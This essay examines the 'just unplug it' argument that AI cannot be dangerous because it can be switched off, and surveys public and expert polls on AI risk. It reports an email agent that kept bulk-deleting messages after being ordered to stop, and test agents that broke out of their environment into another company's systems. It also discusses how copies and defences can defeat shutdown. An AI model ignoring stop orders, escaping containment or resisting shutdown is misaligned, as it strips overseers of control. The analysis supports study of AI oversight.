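# "Just unplug it": public intuitions about whether AI could be a security threat

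## What does "just unplug it" claim?

One participant in an American survey about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) admitted that they did not fully understand the subject and did not "get why the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* includes this remark among the reasons people gave for rejecting a public statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. CAIS had asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

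Staff at Britain's foreign ministry asked nearly the same question, according to *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum whose writer they had invited in to discuss what AI might bring. Some people are more confident than the survey respondent was. *The kill switch* (2016), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, recalls a colleague who thought computers would never be dangerous because "if they got cheeky, you could just pull the plug out".

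"Just unplug it" claims that AI cannot be a serious threat because people can cut its power or its connection. Judging this claim first requires knowing what would have to be unplugged.

### Models, data centres and agents

A model is the trained program that produces an AI system's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. It consists of its weights, a file of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with access to the file can copy it. The file produces answers only when a computer loads it and runs the calculation, and many computers can load the same file at once.

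The largest models need far more computing power than a household machine has, so they run in data centres, which are buildings full of networked computers. When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends the text to a data centre, where a computer works out the answer and sends it back. Closing the chat window ends one conversation, but the model keeps answering everyone else, even if the user switches off the phone. *Can we just pull the plug?* makes this point on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that campaigns against building superhuman AI.

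Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run such an open-weight model, so it might be running outside the developer's data centre.

So "off" is ambiguous. An operator can stop the calculation, which leaves the weights on the disk, ready for a restart. The operator can also delete the weights, which is what Dahlgren takes the phrase to mean in *Just switch it off*. Deleting one file is easy, as Dahlgren grants, but deleting every copy may not be. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a forum post, compares models to computer worms that kept spreading while people unplugged infected machines. The comparison fits small open-weight models better than the largest models, which, unlike worms, are too big to run on most computers.

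An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an outside service like a bank, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, distinguishes the model from the software that carries out its requests, which helps the unplug reply. A model asked to send an email only produces a request to send it. A separate, ordinary program, which holds the password to the account, sends the email. Someone who can't reach the model can therefore still stop the agent by revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. An off switch, meaning any reliable way to stop an AI system, can work through software or the network as well as the power supply.

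### Misuse and loss of control

People who worry about AI have at least two different dangers in mind. Misuse is harm that a person does with AI as a tool. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system acting on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, covers them in separate chapters and lists loss of control under malfunctions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the distinction matters because a misused system may follow its user's harmful purpose accurately, so the cause lies with the user and the remedies differ. Misuse and loss of control can also occur together.

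The unplug reply fits loss of control more naturally than misuse, because people imagine that everyone around a misbehaving machine wants it to stop. Someone misusing a model, however, wants it to keep running, and may be the person who controls the power. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a home computer does not intend to switch it off, though the police could if they found the house. If the fraudster rents a model from a company, the company can close the account, provided it learns what the account is for.

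### The argument in six premises

The survey respondent asked a question and left the argument unstated, but the steps are not hard to supply. To get from "people can switch it off" to "it cannot do serious harm", six things have to be true of any AI system that becomes dangerous:

1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. The system runs in a known place.
3. Someone has the means and the authority to stop it.
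4. That person chooses to.
5. No copy runs elsewhere.
6. Stopping the system also ends the harm it has already set in motion.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a shorter list of what the argument assumes: that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The last condition concerns the harm that stopping a system could cause, which is the main reason someone able to stop it might decline to. Conscious Entities gives the standard example of a computer that runs air traffic control. If it is unplugged, someone has to bring the planes down with pencil and paper. The obvious remedy, which the same post suggests, is to prepare in advance by keeping a simpler back-up system and a way for people to take over by hand. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes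 requiring providers to keep a weaker but more trustworthy system ready, much as hospitals must keep a back-up power supply.

*Can't we just unplug it?* names six properties that make any system, including a company or an epidemic, hard to shut down. Most of them bear on a particular premise of "just unplug it". A system may gain influence too fast for anyone to react, or people may fail to see its power or where it is heading. In either case, nobody notices in time. It may have no single point of failure, or it may spread, so that people have to find several places and stop several copies. Other valuable things may come to depend on it, which gives somebody a motive to keep it running. It may also have defences that can defeat a person who has every right to stop it. The essay adds that a system can be redundant without an AI scheming to make it so. Software engineers already design services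 to keep running if one of the computers loses power, because customers dislike interruptions.

Even if a system is easy to unplug, none of those properties reverses harm it has already set in motion. Sienicki and Sienicki address this by distinguishing between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Once people or other software have acted on an AI system's output, switching off the system may prevent further damage, but the earlier consequences remain.

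All six premises also have to hold at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others. All six would then hold in only about 53% of cases. Nobody has measured the real figures, and the premises are certainly not independent, since a firm that watches its systems closely probably also knows where they run and who may stop them. The example shows only that a series of individually plausible steps can be less likely to succeed than it seems. A failed step need not mean disaster, either. Shutting a system down late is often better than never doing so, and if there are two copies, it may be possible to unplug both.

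### Two cases: a laptop and a rented agent

Take first a program on a single laptop with no network connection, with its owner sitting in front of it. The owner sees on the screen that something has gone wrong. The system is on the desk. The owner has the power button within reach and needs nobody's permission to press it, and since nothing else relies on the program, there is little reason to hesitate. No copy exists, because the owner has made none and the program has no connection through which to send one. So long as nobody has acted on what the screen displayed, no harm is under way either. All six premises hold. (Pulling the plug would not actually work, as the laptop has a battery, but holding down the power button would.)

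A real accident in February 2026 came fairly close to this. Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had given an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages in bulk. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she ordered it to stop by instant message, without effect, and had to run to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer it was running on. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". The case supports the unplug reply fairly well, since she noticed the problem, knew where the program was running, and could stop it from that computer. But stopping it did not undo the deletions. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by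 Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database with a machine-written summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

Suppose a small firm rents an agent from a cloud company, a business that hires out the computers in its data centres. The firm gives the agent access to its email and payment account so it can handle suppliers' bills. One night the agent starts paying the wrong people, perhaps because it has misread an instruction or because a fraudster has sent it a convincing invoice.

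"Just unplug it" assumes that someone will notice the problem in time. The firm uses the agent to pay bills unattended, and a wrong payment looks much like a right one, so the first sign of trouble may be a supplier asking to be paid. Perez describes a faster case, in which an agent sells off an investment portfolio before the owner can read the confirmations.

The firm knows the name of the cloud company but not which machine, or even which building, the agent is using. The cloud company can look that up. It is harder for the victim of an attack to find out where an agent is running. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.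 The episode is evidence against the assumption that people will know where a dangerous system is running, but it also shows that a victim can sometimes stop an intrusion without knowing its source.

The firm that deploys the agent can revoke its passwords and call the bank, the cloud company can halt the computers, and the developer can withdraw the model. Perez argues that, with agents generally, each of these three parties can stop part of the system but none can stop all of it. An employee who notices the problem late at night may not have any of the passwords needed to act.

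Deciding to stop it is the easy part here, because a firm losing money by the hour will put up with a few days of paying bills by hand. The decision would be harder if the same fault appeared in a model that thousands of firms and a few hospitals relied on, and that only the provider could turn off.

Copies are usually not much of a worry with a rented model either. The cloud company may be running the same model for many other customers, but those copies are doing other jobs, and the weights normally stay on the company's machines. The premise fails if the weights get out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that people could easily locate and shut off a rogue system that had reached only a few data centres, but that tracking down one with many copies on consumer hardware or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could be "effectively impossible".

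Stopping the agent does not return the money it has already sent, though the bank may recover some of it. The agent may also have sent suppliers new payment details or scheduled transfers for the following week, and these go ahead even if the agent is no longer running. Perez makes the general point that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, which somebody has to close one by one.

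### The weak claim and the strong claim

"Just unplug it" can mean two things, one a much stronger claim than the other. The weaker claim is that an isolated machine stops when it loses power. This is true, and serious critics of the unplug reply concede much more. Sienicki and Sienicki call switching off a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes it as technically fairly straightforward for systems confined to data centres, though cutting off a large building may be harder in practice.

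The strong claim is that AI therefore cannot be a serious threat. Conscious Entities' colleague was making this claim, which does not follow from the weak one. It needs all six premises to hold for every system that might become dangerous, including systems whose owners want them to do harm. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that people move from one claim to the other because they picture AI as "simple programs running on a laptop", when the software that matters is mostly large and networked. The word "can" probably contributes to the confusion. "We can switch it off" describes an ability, but safety depends on whether people will use that ability in time. They may not if nobody has noticed anything wrong or if the person with the password is asleep.

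Critics of the claim also overstate their case. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* says that "the simple off switch does not exist", yet it predicts that most AI systems will run on servers that people control and monitor, and its own proposal depends on providers being able to turn a model off. Many systems do have an off switch, and the dispute is about how much it can shut down. Refuting a premise of "just unplug it" also doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Someone could give up the strong claim and still think the threat is small, because AI systems can't do much damage or because nobody will trust them with anything important. Those are separate arguments, and they need evidence about what AI systems can do.

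## How worried is the public about AI as a threat?

People say "just unplug it" in reply to a worry that is common in the United States. Six pollsters questioned national samples of Americans about AI between mid-September and mid-October 2026. Three asked about human survival, and the share of worried people ranged from 33% to 73%. The pollsters asked different questions, and opinion almost certainly did not change that much in a month. Comparing the questions helps show what people are afraid of.

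### The polls of autumn 2026

The polls came amid alarming news about AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September a researcher at Anthropic, another leading AI developer, quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

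Public First, a London research firm, ran the earliest of the six polls, questioning 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added the three figures together and reported that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", a line that Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes.

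On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos got a much lower figure when they surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October about a list of possible consequences of AI. In that poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The figures come from ABC's report, which the local news site The Pulse of NH carried as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

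Two of the pollsters separated misuse from loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use models to harm others. The CBS result is a useful check on Quinnipiac's, because making people choose between two fears can suggest that they hold only one.

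The remaining two polls were more about who is in charge of AI. The news agency Reuters and Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. In October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

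Three of these polls produced the figure 73%, which makes them easy to mix up. It is the share of respondents concerned about human survival in one poll, the share who think companies are doing too little in another, and the share who see a high risk of hacking in the third. A headline such as "73% of Americans fear AI" could describe any of the three, so readers wouldn't know which concern the poll measured.

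### Why the figures differ

Wording can explain much of the 40-point gap between the Quinnipiac poll and the ABC poll two weeks later. Chance can't, because polls of this size usually have a margin of error of two or three percentage points. "Concerned" describes a feeling, and people can be concerned about things they consider improbable, as nervous flyers are. To call something "likely", they have to judge its probability. "High risk" is less clear, since some people will take it to mean the event is probable and others that it would be terrible.

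In an earlier poll, conducted for Yahoo in October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely they thought various futures were. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the answers. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes another earlier poll, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine.

| Pollster and date | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
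|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
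| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |

The autumn polls differ much less if one counts only the stronger answers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned; in Politico's, 37% called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain; and in ABC's, 33% said "high risk". The questions differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but "about a third" probably describes the share of Americans who are seriously worried about extinction better than "nearly three-quarters" does.

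The choice of answers also matters on milder questions. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said harm and 34% said good. Gallup (2026) also let people say that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that option, while 39% said more harm. The questions differed in subject too, since Gallup asked about AI's effects on society. Reuters/Ipsos also got 39% for a negative impact on society, but only 11% for a positive one, and everyone else was unsure or didn't answer.

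Answers about what to do are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing, but a choice between those two has no option for people who want to slow down. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

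The safest way to measure a trend is to compare answers to the same pollster's question in different years. The Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. It varies the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from always coming first, and keeps the third in last place. *Pew survey* (Knight, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans are "more concerned than excited", up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% are more excited than concerned. This is good evidence that unease has grown, although it doesn't show what people are uneasy about.

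### A test of the wording

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. Critics objected that the same people had just answered a question about AI becoming more intelligent than humans and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and that the wording seemed to take for granted that AI could end the human race.

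YouGov therefore ran another poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, without the question about intelligence and with the one about risks moved to the end. It first asked about human extinction in general, then listed AI with eight other possible causes. People rated how likely each cause was, and the 10% who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity were not asked how concerned they were. Again, 46% were concerned (18% very and 28% somewhat).

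The order of the questions seems to have mattered little, but YouGov made several changes at once, and two of them could have pushed the answers in opposite directions. In a cleaner test on a different question, about a six-month pause in AI development, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three wordings. Support was 57% for a bare version, 61% when the question cited technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also cited their critics.

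Naming a cause of extinction had a larger effect. Before any cause was mentioned, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is odd, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race also fears that something will. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it. Polls about AI always name a specific threat, which makes it easier to picture.

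AI came fifth of the nine threats on the list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. An answer of "somewhat concerned" may not indicate much worry, since a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about humanity dying out in an alien invasion.

A month later, in May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That is 15 points above YouGov's figure, but it is much easier to agree that AI "could threaten" civilisation than to say you are worried about the end of the human race. Still, a majority already accepted some version of the danger more than three years before the autumn polls.

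Asking people for a number avoids the vagueness of words like "concerned". In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A person who gave either number could truthfully tell a pollster that they were concerned.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

All of these questions mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, instead asked Americans and Dutch people to name, without a list to choose from, the three most likely causes of human extinction this century. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI.

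Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise with 1,452 adults in Britain in the summer of 2024. The researchers used a language model to sort the answers into categories, with robots counted as AI, and checked the results by hand. Climate change was the most common answer at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events were at 25%. AI was at 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

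When YouGov gave British people a list of causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% picked AI, almost twice the share who wrote it in the Rethink Priorities survey, which provided three blank spaces instead. Nearly everyone filled in all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked about two boxes on average, so one would expect the blank spaces to produce higher percentages. This was true of climate change, which got 58% in the Rethink Priorities survey and 38% in YouGov's, but not of AI. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once somebody mentions it, or that they do think of it and leave it out for fear of looking silly.

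A poll that uses a list can rank only the threats the pollster put on it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adult citizens the same kind of question in August 2025. Nuclear war led with 55%, ahead of climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

The open surveys all predate 2026, and more people would probably name AI now, after a summer of news about runaway agents. Even so, recent evidence suggests that AI is not a top concern for most people. In the survey Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Almost all of those who thought extinction likely, 25% of all voters, did not rank AI as a top issue. This need not mean that they were insincere. People asked about political issues may think of rent and hospital bills because they expect politicians to do something about those.

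### Evidence from Russia and Germany

The newest figures come from Russia, where the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November 2026 whether fears of AI getting out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called them definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The share calling them justified rose with age, from 49% among people under 30 to 68% among those over 60. In the United States, younger people are more concerned. In 2023 YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over, and the Associated Press still found more concern among the young in October 2026. The questions differ, though, and people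 can call others' fears justified without being worried themselves.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person saw 15 of 71 short statements about the future of AI and rated how likely each was to come true within ten years, how risky it was for them, how useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average risk rating was about 35 and the experts' was about 19. The public judged the developments slightly useless (−5), while the experts judged them useful (15). Both groups rated the developments negatively overall, with averages of −20 for the public and −4 for the experts.

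The experts generally thought the statements were more likely to come true than the public did. The public rated some statements as more likely than the experts did, including "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans." The two groups largely agreed about criminal use of AI, so they disagreed much more about loss of control than about misuse.

This is weak evidence that the public is mistaken. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and by writing to authors in the field. About two-thirds came from Germany, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. Since each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, the experts' average for each statement is based on about 25 ratings. The study also shows only that the two groups differ, so deciding which is right would require other evidence.

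It is also unclear whether people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026, found the opposite pattern for a different fear. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, states that 46% of weekly AI users feared it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

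### Which threats people find plausible

Extinction usually ranks well below less dramatic harms when pollsters ask about both. In the ABC poll, the share who saw a high risk was 73% for hacking, 65% for job losses, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality, with extinction last of the five. Worry about work has grown quickly. In March 2026, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). When Fox News asked voters in April whether AI helps or hurts privacy, 63% said it hurts (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

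The Chapman survey found two fears about AI in the national top ten: damage to politics (52%) and damage to the economy (50%). Gazzetta's headline calls this AI's first appearance in the top ten, but the researchers had not asked specifically about AI in earlier years, so it could hardly have appeared before.

Most of these harms don't require a robot. Hacking and invasions of privacy happen through a digital channel, meaning any route by which software affects the world, such as networks, accounts, payments or messages to people. If 73% of Americans see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, most Americans already accept that AI can do damage far from the computer it runs on. Some may not be thinking of AI acting by itself, though, because "AI hacking secure computer systems" could also describe a criminal using AI as a tool. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 63%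 of the 2,000 adults in a September 2025 Bullfinch Group poll said yes when asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous". The question gave as examples developing weapons of mass destruction and "blackmailing users". The first suggests a person misusing AI and the second sounds more like AI acting by itself, so a yes could mean either.

When pollsters distinguish human misuse of AI from autonomous AI agents, more Americans put misuse first, the threat against which "just unplug it" helps least. The reply is more relevant to the concerns of the 33% who told Quinnipiac that autonomous agents worried them more.

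None of these figures shows how people reach their answers. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all about human survival. Some may think that someone would turn a dangerous system off, while others may think that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, trust the engineers, or never have considered the matter. The answers of the 73% who were concerned are just as hard to interpret, since a person can believe that an off switch exists and still worry that nobody will press it. The eight in ten who want the government to keep AI under human control could also include people who think control is easy.

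Some people probably have no settled view. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have said both. People who give the same answer may also be imagining different events. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, but he also mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". *Politico*, a report on the Public First poll in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, points out that AI could destroy humanity without any deliberate attack if people hand over decisions to systems they can't direct. An off switch seems a better answer to killer robots than to that kind of loss of control. To find out how many people are counting on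 the switch, pollsters would have to ask about it, or at least ask people for their reasons.

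## How many people say AI could simply be switched off?

In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 American adults the CAIS statement on extinction risk and asked them whether they agreed with it and to explain why, briefly and in their own words. Few of those who disagreed wrote that people would keep control of AI, and fewer still mentioned switching it off.

### The reasons people gave

Nearly a third of the sample, 342 people, disagreed with the statement. One researcher sorted their comments into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could count under several themes, but only for what the person had written. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction, although the writer would presumably deny it.

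| Theme | What people wrote, in substance | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Climate change, war or something else matters more | 36% | 123 |
| Not extinction | AI will not wipe out humanity | 23.4% | 80 |
| Not yet | AI is no threat at present | 21.6% | 74 |
| Control | AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| Benefits | AI will do a lot of good | 8.8% | 30 |
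| Not capable | AI is not intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5% | 17 |
| Science fiction | The fear comes from films | 2.9% | 10 |
| Not physical | AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

The statement's wording probably helped to put "other priorities" first. Many people objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone can reject that comparison and still think AI is dangerous, so they don't need to argue that it could be switched off. A statement saying only that AI might become dangerous could well have drawn more comments about switching it off.

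The 30 or so people who mentioned control made up 8.8% of the 31.2% who disagreed, or about 2.7% of the whole sample. Most of them don't seem to have had an off switch in mind. Of the ten control comments that Rethink Priorities prints, five are about people programming AI ("It will only do as programmed"). Two others rely on regulation or careful handling, and another points out that companies already filter illegal and sexual content out of AI's answers. Only one mentions stopping the machine, from the respondent who didn't understand why the computer "cannot just be shut off".

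If those ten comments are typical of the 30, about three people in the whole sample, or roughly 0.3%, mentioned switching AI off. This estimate is very rough because Rethink Priorities presumably chose the comments to illustrate the theme, but the true share can't be far above 2.7% unless the coders missed many relevant comments.

The belief that people program AI and the belief that they can unplug it are also different reasons not to worry. Someone who thinks AI can only follow its programming expects it never to misbehave, while someone who thinks people can just unplug it accepts that it might misbehave but doesn't think this would matter much.

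### How far to trust the 2.7%

The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the researchers did not weight it to match the American population. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and this younger half mentioned other priorities more often than the older half (43.3% compared with 27.8%). Even with a representative sample of this size, the true figure for control could be anywhere from about 2% to 4% because of chance.

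More than two-thirds of the sample agreed with the statement or had no opinion, and the researchers did not code their comments. Some of these people may also have had an off switch in mind, since a person can think that AI deserves attention and still think that being able to turn it off is a large part of the solution.

Other people may have been relying on an off switch without saying so. Many of those who answered "not yet" treated AI's harmlessness in 2023 as reason enough not to worry. Rethink Priorities suggests they might also have assumed, for example, that people could respond quickly if the danger grew. That assumption is close to the unplug reply, but waiting also makes sense to someone who expects engineers to make AI safe long before anyone needs to stop it. The "not yet" group had 74 people, so even a minority of them could outnumber everyone who mentioned control.

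The reasons people give may not be their real ones either. Rethink Priorities warns that people often form an opinion first and look for a justification when asked. They may also have several reasons but write down only one, so answering that one would not change their opinion.

The comments are also dated. One person recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. "Not yet" must be harder to say after the Hugging Face break-in, and some people who used to say it may now give another reason. Nobody seems to have repeated the study to find out. The closest newer work, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), sorted open answers from members of the American public into 86 fears and 75 hopes, but it didn't ask why anyone was unafraid.

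### When the pollster supplies the answer

More British people picked AI from a list of threats than wrote it down unprompted, and people may likewise be more likely to agree with a reason for not worrying than to volunteer it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agree that generative AI systems, the kind that produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". Only a handful of people volunteered much the same idea in 2023, in their comments about programming. The two studies also differ in their samples and dates, but the gap is so large that prompting probably explains most of it.

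The Wisconsin result doesn't show that four in ten Americans would endorse "just unplug it". Respondents were rating the AI systems they know, and may expect future ones to be different. Some may also fear that people will misuse AI.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters surveyed on 10–11 June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This doesn't mean that 86% think AI could simply be switched off, since a voter who asks for a guarantee may well doubt that the switch exists now. But the result does show that the idea of switching AI off makes sense to most voters once a pollster brings it up, so its rarity in the 2023 comments can't be because people find it strange.

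### What AI experts think

No pollster appears to have asked the general public whether AI could simply be switched off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and 35% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

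So some people who know about computers also give the unplug reply. Experts were slightly more divided on it than on any of the other eight statements. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71, and AI safety researchers 1.29, which is close to unanimous strong disagreement. Opinions also varied with how soon people wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

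The 35% may be too low for AI experts as a whole. Only about one in ten of those Field contacted replied, and he acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. The word "always" also makes the statement rather strong, so an expert who thinks people can usually turn an AI system off could reasonably disagree with it.

Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms, including "scalable oversight", which means methods for keeping control of AI systems and judging their work as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

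Experts who know why advanced AI is hard to supervise are probably less likely to think it could simply be switched off, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because the comparison rests on few people. About 23% of the participants knew the term that well, which would be about 26 people if everyone answered, and 15% of 26 is about four. A rough calculation from those numbers puts the true gap anywhere between about 10 and 40 percentage points.

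Even a large gap wouldn't show that knowledge changes minds, because people who already doubt that an advanced AI could be turned off have a good reason to read about oversight, and may make a career of it. The sample included about ten safety researchers (9% of participants), most of them from an AI safety fellowship where they would almost certainly have come across the term. Suppose all ten knew the term and none agreed with the statement. Without them, four of the remaining 16 people who knew the term would have agreed, or 25%, and the gap would shrink from 26 points to 16. The remaining gap could still have other causes, such as differences between academics who follow debates about safety and those who don't.

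Experts who thought we could always turn AI off were also more likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Someone who holds all three views may never have considered separately whether AI could be switched off.

Field ran a better test of whether information changes minds, randomly assigning each participant to read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI misuse that avoided AGI and extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

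### Reasons given in long interviews

Podcast guests can explain their views at much greater length than people answering an open-ended survey question. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview show that often covers AI, argued about AI's risks between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break each opinion into a reasoning chain, meaning a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, and then group the chains that relied on the same mechanism. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196 of them.

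The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Control was a major theme, and the pessimists raised it most. Their most common argument, in 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. The argument in another 11 chains was that the technology was moving faster than people's ability to oversee it.

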